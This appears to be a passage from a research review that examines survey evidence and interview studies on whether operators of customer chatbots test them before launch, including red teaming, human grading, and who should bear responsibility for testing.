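Only the World Economic Forum's question mentions timing. A team that first red-teamed its chatbot a month after launch could truthfully report red-teaming in Applause's survey. The OneTrust figure is even less relevant to pre-launch testing, because a person who approves replies while the application is running is supervising it. The 51% of respondents named this as their main method, so some of them may also test before launch.

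Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed a large sample about AI already in use, asking whether security staff can see it, what it can change, and whether anyone can stop an agent before it acts. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how many organizations test before launch.

The sponsors' interests are a reason to read the survey questions closely, but not to assume that anyone made up the answers. Applause benefits if companies believe they do too little red teaming, but it also published the figures for the other techniques in the same chart, so readers can see that red teaming was one option among several.

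### How the headlines changed the findings

insideHPC's *Survey* reported the 2025 result correctly: 33% of respondents used red teaming. It also mentioned more than 4,400 participants, most of whom were consumers. Only 619 people answered the question about techniques, so the famous third is about 200 people.

Digitalisation World's *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications* restated this as a third of organizations using "rigorous testing practices like red teaming". ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws* opened with the stronger claim that only a third "employ adequate testing practices".

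ITPro's reading misdescribes the survey. More than half of the respondents did usability testing, and in a separate question 61% said people graded the AI's replies. Applause didn't measure whether the testing was adequate, though someone may reasonably believe that testing without red teaming is not. Under ITPro's reading, a pharmacy would fail if it ran only plain dosage questions, even if it ran 300 and had a pharmacist check every reply, but would pass if its developer tried a single jailbreak.

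The results were also reported as shares of organizations, although the respondents were individuals. Applause drew its 2026 respondents partly from uTest, its own community of software testers, and several of them may work for the same company, so a third of respondents is not necessarily a third of companies.

TechRadar's *Businesses are finally taking action to crack down on AI security risks* similarly changed the meaning of the higher figure. It described the 64% as firms that assess "AI risks" before deployment, but the question covered only security. A reviewer could approve a tool after checking where the vendor stores data and who can log in, without reading any of the tool's answers.

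In 2025, 69% of small organizations told the World Economic Forum that they had no process for assessing AI tools. The Forum described them as lacking "adequate safeguards", which overstates the data, because a small organization with no formal process might still have a good output filter.

According to PPC Land, 40% of respondents in the OneTrust survey had defined AI governance centrally but had not systematically put it into practice, and only 15% had it fully in operation. Some of the organizations that told the World Economic Forum they had a process may therefore not follow it consistently.

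Google Cloud's *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025), its page about the Cloud Security Alliance survey, reports that more than 90% of security teams have started trying out AI, or intend to, for jobs such as spotting threats, controlling access and red teaming. This figure is easy to misread because it covers teams that use or plan to use AI for security work, not teams that attack their own chatbots before launch.

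### How one population yields both 30% and 65%

Suppose 100 companies are each about to launch one customer chatbot. Some have the security department review the product, some put ordinary customer questions to it, and some red-team it. The numbers here are invented:

| What the company did | Companies | Security review | Ordinary questions | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
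| Security review and ordinary questions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Security review only | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary questions and red teaming | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Ordinary questions only | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 70 | 30 |

Survey results depend on which kind of testing researchers ask about. In the same group of companies, 65% might say they do security reviews, 30% red teaming and 90% a check of any kind. Headlines based on these figures could seem to contradict each other even if researchers surveyed every company and all the answers were truthful.

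The 65% and the 30% can't simply be added or averaged, because 25 companies are in both groups. The 65% also leaves out some companies that looked at the chatbot's replies. Twenty companies reviewed the chatbot's security without asking it anything, and 25 tested its replies without a security review.

The figures can also depend on who answers the survey. Suppose ten of the 35 companies without a security review have a written policy that requires one, but nobody follows it. If executives at those ten companies say they conduct reviews and engineers say they don't, the result would be 75% in a survey of executives and 65% in a survey of engineers.

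### Who answers and who is missing

There is some evidence that leaders report more safety work than their staff do. The Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports a survey of 536 practitioners and 57 senior executives by the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. Half of the executives said their organization had a formal AI risk program, compared with 36% of the practitioners.

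The 14-point gap is imprecise because there were only 57 executives. If both groups were random samples, the real gap could be anywhere from almost zero to about 28 points. The two groups may also work for different companies. The gap is still a reason for caution about the 64%, because 544 of the World Economic Forum's 804 respondents (68%) were chief executives, chief information security officers or other top executives.

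Applause's respondents are closer to the work, but they aren't typical either. A company that employs software testers, or whose staff belong to a community of testers, is probably more likely than average to test its AI. If so, the red-teaming figures are too high for operators in general.

The biggest gap in these surveys is their coverage of small operators. Only 5% of Cybersecurity Insiders' respondents worked for organizations with fewer than 500 employees, and the World Economic Forum counts employers with up to 1,000 employees as "small" in its 2026 edition. Shop owners who install a chatbot plugin and creators of custom GPTs have little chance of appearing in either survey.

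Larger organizations seem much more likely to assess AI tools. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 edition, 59% of large organizations had a process for doing so, compared with 46% of medium-sized and 31% of small ones. If this pattern extends to organizations smaller than those surveyed, the rate among very small operators would be lower still. The plugin study by Kaya and colleagues is consistent with this, since some of the website owners hadn't noticed that their chatbots had stopped working.

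Cybersecurity Insiders gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, which is correct for a random sample of 1,253. That margin covers only chance variation in who was sampled. It does not account for whole groups of operators that the survey hardly reached, and a larger sample drawn the same way would not fix this.

### Whether more organizations are testing

The best evidence of a trend comes from the World Economic Forum, which asked the same question in two consecutive years. The share answering yes rose from 37% to 64%. Chance alone would almost never produce a rise that large in random samples of these sizes.

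The samples weren't random, however, and the second was two and a half times as large as the first. The second may also have included more large organizations, which could explain part of the rise but not all of it. At the 2025 rates, even a sample made up entirely of large organizations would have given only 59%.

The answer choices are a more serious problem. In 2025 the World Economic Forum published only "yes" and "no" results, while in 2026 respondents could choose between periodic reviews, a single review, "no" and "don't know". If the 2025 respondents had only two choices, someone whose company had checked a tool once might have said no, thinking that one check isn't a process, but could have reported a single review in 2026.

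If all 24% who chose "once" would have said no under the old choices, the rise would be from 37% to 40%, which could easily be chance. That extreme case is unlikely, since many people would probably call a single review before deployment a process. A real increase seems more likely than not, but its size is uncertain. When the World Economic Forum compares the two years, it counts the 7% who didn't know as "no". The often repeated figure of a third of organizations without a process therefore includes them, and 29% said they had none.

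Applause's figures suggest a smaller rise in red teaming. Its 2025 survey had one option covering adversarial testing and red teaming, which 32.5% of respondents chose. The 2026 survey had separate options, and 39% chose human-led red teaming while 23% chose automated red teaming. The share doing some red teaming in 2026 was therefore at least 39%, or 62% if nobody chose both. It could be higher still because Applause listed testing by outside crowds separately.

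The true figure within that range may be about half, but this is a guess based on sample sizes. Applause also asked who performs red teaming or safety evaluations, and 607 people answered, compared with 1,215 for the question about techniques. The guess assumes that Applause put the question about who performs this testing only to people who did some, but the company doesn't say who received it.

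In 2025, 61% of Applause's respondents said people graded prompts and responses, and in 2026 about 61% reported evaluations by people. The wording differed slightly between the two years, but there is no sign of growth comparable to the large rise in security reviews.

### The best estimates for each kind of check

The surveys support a separate range for each kind of check, and each applies only to the sort of people who answered:

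- **Security review before deployment:** 40% to 64% of organizations in the World Economic Forum's sample. The lower figure counts only those that review periodically.
- **Red teaming:** about a third of Applause's respondents in 2025, and between 39% and roughly 62% in 2026. These are software professionals, and some of the testing may have taken place after launch.
- **People grading the replies:** about 61% of the same kind of respondents in both years, with the same doubt about timing.
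- **Formal validation of any kind:** at most 84% of the OneTrust sample, since 16% said they had none. This includes organizations that only supervise the AI while it is running.
- **Testing a customer application against the operator's own rules before launch:** no figure.

More than half of companies with their own software teams probably look at some of a chatbot's replies before customers do, because human grading is common and easy to do informally. The share that write down a rule, build a test set for it and choose a pass mark in advance is surely smaller, but the surveys can't show by how much. Any percentage for small shops and individual creators would be a guess.

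### What nobody has counted

These percentages all count people or organizations, not applications. If ten companies had ten chatbots each and every company tested only its most prominent one, all ten could say that they test, but 90 of the 100 chatbots would launch untested. The tested share would be even lower if the surveys counted configurations, because a company that tested its chatbot in January and rewrote the system prompt in March has launched a configuration it didn't test.

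The published figures also show little about the quality of the tests. None of them include the number of inputs, the failure rate or whether the tester used the finished application rather than the model alone. Trying five questions in an afternoon and running the pharmacy's 600 inputs with a pharmacist checking the grades would both count as human evaluation. A survey of evaluation practice among Microsoft's teams is more detailed, but it covers only one company, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for operators in general.

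Testing budgets are a poor measure of how many organizations test before launch. In Applause's 2026 survey, about 10% of respondents had no dedicated budget for testing AI, but a company can test without one. Thirty percent said their testing budget had grown faster than their development budget, but a fast-growing budget may have started at almost nothing.

It is also unclear how often a bad result stops a launch. Applause describes a credit card provider that postponed a restaurant chatbot after testers found that it ignored the cuisine they asked for, but one customer's case isn't enough to tell how common such delays are. In Applause's *Testing AI in 2026* (2026), 46.5% of respondents said they relied on human sentiment and usability to decide whether an AI feature was ready. This standard would be dangerous for the pharmacy, because a parent would probably be pleased with a chatbot that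 quickly worked out a dose.

Researchers could ask more precise questions about the last application each operator launched: who tested it before launch, which version they tested, how many inputs they used, which rules they tested it against, and what changed as a result. Asking for the test record as well would show how many of the yes answers are supported by evidence.

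## Studies of whether operators have the expertise to test

Surveys can count how many organizations claim to test, but not how many test well. Interviews and user studies examine testing more closely. Most of those described here have between 12 and 22 participants, so they help identify what goes wrong but are poor for estimating how often.

Testing also takes several different skills. The pharmacy needs people who can:

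- decide whether "follow the leaflet, which says two tablets" counts as dosage advice;
- imagine what a worried parent or a bored teenager might type;
- choose enough questions, of the right kinds, for the result to mean something;
- grade the replies consistently;
- find out why a reply went wrong and fix it without breaking something else.

A pharmacist knows about medicines but may have none of the other skills needed to test a chatbot. The developer who built the chatbot may be good at fixing it but know nothing about medicines.

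### How product teams test

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025 for *Results-Actionability Gap*. The interviewees mostly build products on rented models. Their products included a training chatbot, a legal document tool and a service for municipalities, and their employers ranged from firms with fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies.

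Twelve of the 19 began with what they called "vibe checks", trying some prompts and noticing whether the replies felt right. Only three could explain what they did with any clarity. A designer working on a creative writing assistant came closest to a method. She ran the same prompt for different characters, judged whether each reply sounded like a real person, and recorded scores out of ten in a spreadsheet.

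Seventeen participants collected feedback from users, 15 worked with domain experts and 13 tried automated tests, though only three actively used LLM judges. Eleven were trying to make their informal checks reusable, and most of those had made less progress than they wanted.

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable models, and that researchers should help teams do them more systematically instead of replacing them. This is convincing for a writing assistant, where testers are judging whether a character sounds right. It is less convincing for the pharmacy, because a clear and kind reply may feel fine to the tester even if it states the wrong dose. The tester's impression also leaves no record to compare with next month's results.

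Large companies have similar trouble. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar et al., 2024) draws on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses from product teams at Microsoft. According to a summary by van der Maden and colleagues, only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms and 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc. The summary doesn't explain what counted as "proper", so the first figure is only a rough indication. It still suggests that money and technical staff don't guarantee good tests. The 19 independently arrived at many of the Microsoft teams' solutions, such as working with experts to define their own metrics.

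### Getting hold of domain experts

The teams that worked with domain experts consulted them repeatedly. Lawyers checked one product's legal accuracy, and interior designers scored another's answers. This is sensible because an expert can both identify a wrong reply and explain why it is wrong.

Involving experts in testing also takes money and time. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies deal with fairness, safety, privacy and similar concerns. In two of the studies, participants said they had tried to involve experts in evaluating a model but failed because the budget was too small and the timetables didn't match. In healthcare, physicians and pharmacists often had no time for repeated sessions, even when developers wanted them. A pharmacy that tests its own application already employs pharmacists,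 but it still has to take one away from the counter.

People who specialize in attacking models may have little contact with domain experts. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of adversarial prompts. None had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming. One said that a machine can't reliably judge instructions for making poison gas and that a professional has to check their accuracy.

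Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students and only three came from industry, so they do not represent well the specialists an operator might hire. Their work can still affect operators, because anyone who tests with a public attack dataset adopts its creators' idea of harm. One participant mostly chose prompts about illegal activities because he considered fake news about celebrities less severe. That was reasonable for his research, but a celebrity magazine that tested its chatbot with those prompts could miss fake news about celebrities, which is a more relevant risk for it.

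### Imagining what users will do

Some of the product teams found it hard to imagine what users would ask. They tested only the "happy path", in which the user behaves as the designer expects. For the pharmacy, that would mean testing questions about opening hours and perhaps one straightforward question about ibuprofen.

Nineteen of the 22 attack specialists worked only on single messages, although several said that conversations were more revealing. Even a skilled specialist working this way could miss faults like those in City Developments' chatbot and the talking bear, which appeared as conversations went on.

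Practitioners who build applications for customers seem more aware of ordinary misuse. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five people who work on products such as banking chatbots and call-center summaries. The interviewees expected users to type irrelevant or nonsensical things to see what the chatbot would do. They also tested for mentions of subjects that were forbidden for a particular client, such as a competitor's products. When they lacked the expertise to test for abusive or sexual content, they sometimes hired an outside firm.

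A language model can help operators think of test cases, but how many failures they find depends on what they ask for. Lee and Kahng had a model write comments to test a content moderation prompt, and checked the prompt's decisions against four invented moderation policies. When they asked for typical comments, 3% exposed a mistake. Asking for comments that would make the prompt fail raised this to 50%, and their own method, which targets cases the prompt leaves ambiguous, reached 64%. An operator who asks a chatbot for "some test questions" and sees no failures has therefore learned little about the hard cases. The easy questions are still useful for estimating how often ordinary customers will see a failure, if they resemble what customers type.

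### How many questions are enough

The interview studies give the weakest evidence on whether operators understand sampling, because they record what people say they do and don't test their grasp of statistics. Some of the accounts are still worrying. One of the five practitioners said that three developers had spent an hour or two sending about 100 queries in all and checking the logs. If the results looked good, the team settled on that system prompt. Even if none of the 100 queries had produced a failure, and they had been independent and typical of real use, the true failure rate could have been as high as 3%. The queries were also unlikely to be typical, since three developers thought them up in an hour or two.

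Operators are also weak at running tests repeatedly. One participant in van der Maden's study described a model that worked "two times in five". Someone who tried it once would have a 40% chance of seeing it work and might well stop testing. A participant who builds tools for law enforcement took a better approach. After some informal prompting, he generated replies across different models, prompts and temperature settings and gave them to users in a spreadsheet to rate.

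Professional evaluators can neglect repeatability too. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job was to check whether applications stereotype or demean social groups, or ignore that they exist. Half worked at big technology companies, and the interviews took place between June and August 2024. When deciding whether to use a public test, most participants didn't consider whether it gives similar results each time. Harvey and colleagues suspect that participants had usually already rejected the test for other reasons, which seems likely given their other comments about public tests.

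### Deciding what counts as a failure

All 12 of Harvey's participants had rejected public tests because the tests didn't fit their applications. One needed workplace scenarios, but the available tests covered casual chat. Several had found mislabeled examples, and one had found that many samples in a gender bias dataset merely contained words about gender. Half were uncomfortable using public datasets or benchmarks because the answers may have been in a model's training data. These participants knew enough to recognize the tests' flaws, but a less experienced operator might run the same tests and trust the score.

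Interpreting a score is hard even for experienced people. "You end up with a number", one of the 12 said, and then have to decide when that number becomes a problem. Thirteen of the 19 product practitioners also struggled to define what they were measuring or what result would be good. One practitioner's team chose groundedness, which is whether an answer is supported by the documents the application retrieved, because her colleagues objected to it less than to the alternatives. Groundedness would be a bad main measure for the pharmacy, because a dose copied correctly from a leaflet is grounded even if it is wrong for the patient.

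The people grading may also disagree for good reasons. One team tested a training chatbot with a young Black woman, who found it patronizing, which nobody on the team had noticed. In another team's trial of a voice assistant, the engineers saw a bug, but the user thought the assistant had done exactly what she wanted. In the red-teaming study, one participant couldn't decide whether a prompt about smoking cannabis was harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one where he worked.

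Operators can resolve some of these disagreements by writing down a rule. The pharmacy only needs to check whether a reply contains a dose, without deciding whether that dose is harmful in general. But the interviews suggest that many teams start grading before they have agreed on a rule.

Operators still need judgment to use ready-made tools. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one measured, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. The tools in that study were for conventional machine learning, but an operator could misuse a scanner's scorecard in the same way.

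### From a bad score to a fix

Seventeen of the 19 product practitioners had trouble turning test results into improvements. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the "results-actionability gap". One cause is vague feedback. The woman who found the chatbot patronizing had a valid complaint, but the team couldn't tell from it whether to change the persona, the tone or the length of the replies.

The other cause is that an application has many parts, so a low score could come from the prompt, the model, the search step or several of them together. One participant said his team had to develop a separate set of tests to identify a likely cause. Others gave up looking and rebuilt the application because that was easier.

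Some teams found problems and launched anyway. One participant described the typical response when results arrive late in development: "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." Another had asked whether her company would withdraw the product if its groundedness score was bad, and nobody answered. She also said some teams launch without evaluating at all.

Harvey and colleagues had already heard about part of this gap in 2024, before Van der Maden and colleagues presented it as a new finding. Participants in the 2024 study said they put off measuring harms that they had no clear way to reduce. This is understandable for a busy team, but risky. Even if nobody could stop its chatbot from giving out doses, the pharmacy would want to know about the problem so that it could decide not to launch.

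The remedies that van der Maden and colleagues suggest are cheap:

1. For each component, write down the most likely failure, how the team will notice it and what it can adjust in response.
2. Keep a log of what the team changed and what happened, and have experts explain why a reply is wrong.
3. Change one thing at a time, and measure the effect before changing the next.

The researchers drew their advice partly from the more successful teams, but they didn't test whether it helps other teams. The advice fits well with IMDA's component tests. IMDA published its kit after the interviews, so the study can't show whether a team that followed the kit would still get stuck.

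### Lack of skill or lack of time

In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, even people responsible for this kind of work often lacked the expertise or training to do it well. More than 120 also reported that companies gave it less priority than building and releasing products. These are counts of papers, so they don't show that three-quarters of companies have either problem. Researchers tend to study difficulties, many of the papers concern fairness in models that companies trained themselves, and the review excludes studies that covered only public-sector developers. Still, the findings are strikingly consistent across six years and many separate groups of participants.

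Operators who lack the time to test can appear to lack the skill. Participants in several studies said that short deadlines had limited them to superficial checks, even though they knew how to do better. They need a launch date that allows for testing and a manager who will accept a bad result, and training wouldn't help them much.

Startups found it harder than large technology companies did to get support for this work. Van der Maden and colleagues heard similar complaints from a five-person startup and a large enterprise, though they didn't compare organizations systematically. These findings could both be true if small and large teams face the same technical difficulties but small teams have fewer hours to spend on them.

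Before 2022, many developers had never tested for fairness, and some hadn't heard of the available tools. Studies since 2023 more often describe regular procedures, dedicated staff, and teams that adapt public tools to their own needs. Deng and colleagues conclude that awareness has grown faster than skill, and that generative AI has widened the gap because its possible outputs are so varied.

### An experiment with beginners and a testing tool

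Lee and Kahng ran a small experiment that comes closer to showing whether help would make beginners better testers, which interviews can't do. They recruited 16 university students in South Korea who often used generative AI and had taken an AI course or had similar experience. Each student wrote instructions for a model that moderates online comments. The model was supposed to allow criticism but block personal attacks, slurs and serious unproven accusations.

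Every student did this twice, for a campus forum and for restaurant reviews, with up to ten minutes for each. One time they had a plain editor and had to invent their own test comments. The other time they had a tool that worked in a loop:

1. It generated comments that the current instructions might handle badly.
2. The student marked a wrong decision and explained the mistake.
3. It generated three similar comments, to check whether the explanation held for those too.
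4. It suggested a change to the instructions and reran every saved comment.

Afterwards, the students labeled 20 real comments according to their intended policy, and Lee and Kahng compared those labels with the model's decisions.

| | Plain editor | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of test comments | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Share of test comments that exposed a failure | 26.7% | 51.9% |
| Students who put concrete examples in their instructions | 2 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
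| Average number of decisions that changed, out of 20 | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| Agreement with the student's own labels (F1 score) | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The rise in F1 score is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024), but the difference in changed decisions could be. Four students using the plain editor rewrote the instructions without changing any of the 20 decisions, and they could easily have believed they had improved the application. This is a good reason to rerun a fixed set of cases after every edit, which takes no special skill.

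The experiment can't separate the effects of better testing and better writing, because the tool also suggested wording for the instructions. At an F1 score of 0.69, the student and the model still disagreed a good deal. The students also felt more confident that the model would behave as they intended, and a tool that raised an operator's confidence faster than it improved the application would be dangerous.

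In a simulation with the same tool, Lee and Kahng replaced the students with fixed rules that never made an inconsistent judgment. The model's accuracy on the real comments rose from 41% to 59% over eight rounds and had levelled off by then, which suggests a limit even when judgments are consistent. Many of the comments were borderline cases and the model was small, so a simpler rule on a stronger model might do much better.

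### Novices, domain experts and specialists

None of these studies gave the same application to novices, domain experts and red-team specialists and compared what each group found. Lee and Kahng compared two tools used by similar students. In Deng's review, only two of the 161 studies included any controlled experiment.

Individual cases suggest that each group finds different problems. Knovel's testers found a permission fault without financial expertise, an activist on eating disorders recognized that Tessa's advice was dangerous, and visitors to the Chevrolet dealership's website needed neither kind of knowledge to find problems with its chatbot. But nobody knows how many other people tried those chatbots and noticed nothing, so these cases don't show which group is best at testing.

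A fair comparison would be relatively easy to run. Researchers could plant ten known faults in a copy of a shop's chatbot, give each group the same number of hours, and count the faults and false alarms each reported. They could also test mixed pairs, since a pharmacist working with a red-teamer may find more faults than either would alone.

### Who should do the work

If operators often lack the skill or time to test their applications, someone else could do it. OpenAI has argued for leaving the testing to operators, who know things about their applications that outsiders don't. For example, only a pharmacy knows its own dosage rule and sees every change to its catalogue. Lee and Kahng expect that small companies and individual developers will increasingly need to red-team their own applications without a large organization's resources.

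Some of the best-known failures, including those of New York City's chatbot, took little skill to find. An operator that can't design a statistical sample can still ask its chatbot the twenty questions customers ask most often and check the answers.

New York's case weakens this argument, because its own agencies had the necessary knowledge and its chatbot still gave the public wrong answers. Operators who know the rules don't necessarily test. They also have little incentive to, since the law rarely requires them to test a customer chatbot, and a shop owner may never hear about a bad reply.

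The argument for moving safety testing to developers, platforms or outside testers is based on scale as well as skill. A platform can hire a few specialists and protect thousands of customers. When the maker of the most popular website chatbot plugin fixed the forged-message problem, every shop that installed the update benefited.

But a platform can't test for a rule it hasn't been given. Outside testers can learn the rule, but only by taking up the operator's time, as the Singapore case studies showed. An operator who hires a specialist therefore needs less expertise, but still needs some.

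A legal duty to test wouldn't by itself give operators the expertise to do it. Deng and colleagues found that companies invest more in responsible AI when they expect regulation. They also describe studies of finance, human resources and healthcare in which organizations formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to anyone with the right expertise. A duty on operators could have the same result unless it came with usable procedures or affordable testers.

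The evidence fits a division of the work better than it fits either side's full claim:

| Task | Who is best placed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule and settling doubtful cases | Operator, with a domain expert | Nobody else knows what the application is supposed to refuse |
| Trying widely known attacks | Model developer, platform or outside tester | The same attacks work on many applications |
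| Checking how the software stores and labels messages | Platform or plugin maker | Operators often can't see or change it |
| Planning the sample and validating the judge | Outside tester, or an operator following a published procedure | Few product teams seem to have this skill |
| Retesting after a change | Operator, with notice from its suppliers | A test of the old version doesn't cover the new one |

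Competent testing depends on suppliers, perhaps more than operators realize. Even a skilled operator cannot test a chatbot competently if the supplier changes it without notice. The National Eating Disorders Association said this happened with its chatbot, Tessa.

This division leaves out the person who builds a chatbot in an afternoon and has no budget for a tester. Platforms could help by including a short test in the setup form. The owner would state one thing the chatbot must never do, the platform would generate fifty attempts to make it do that, and the owner would read the replies. Lee and Kahng's results give some reason to think beginners would find more failures this way, though nobody has tried it with shop owners. An owner who won't read fifty replies can still make the application safer by narrowing what it does, as OpenAI's guide suggests.
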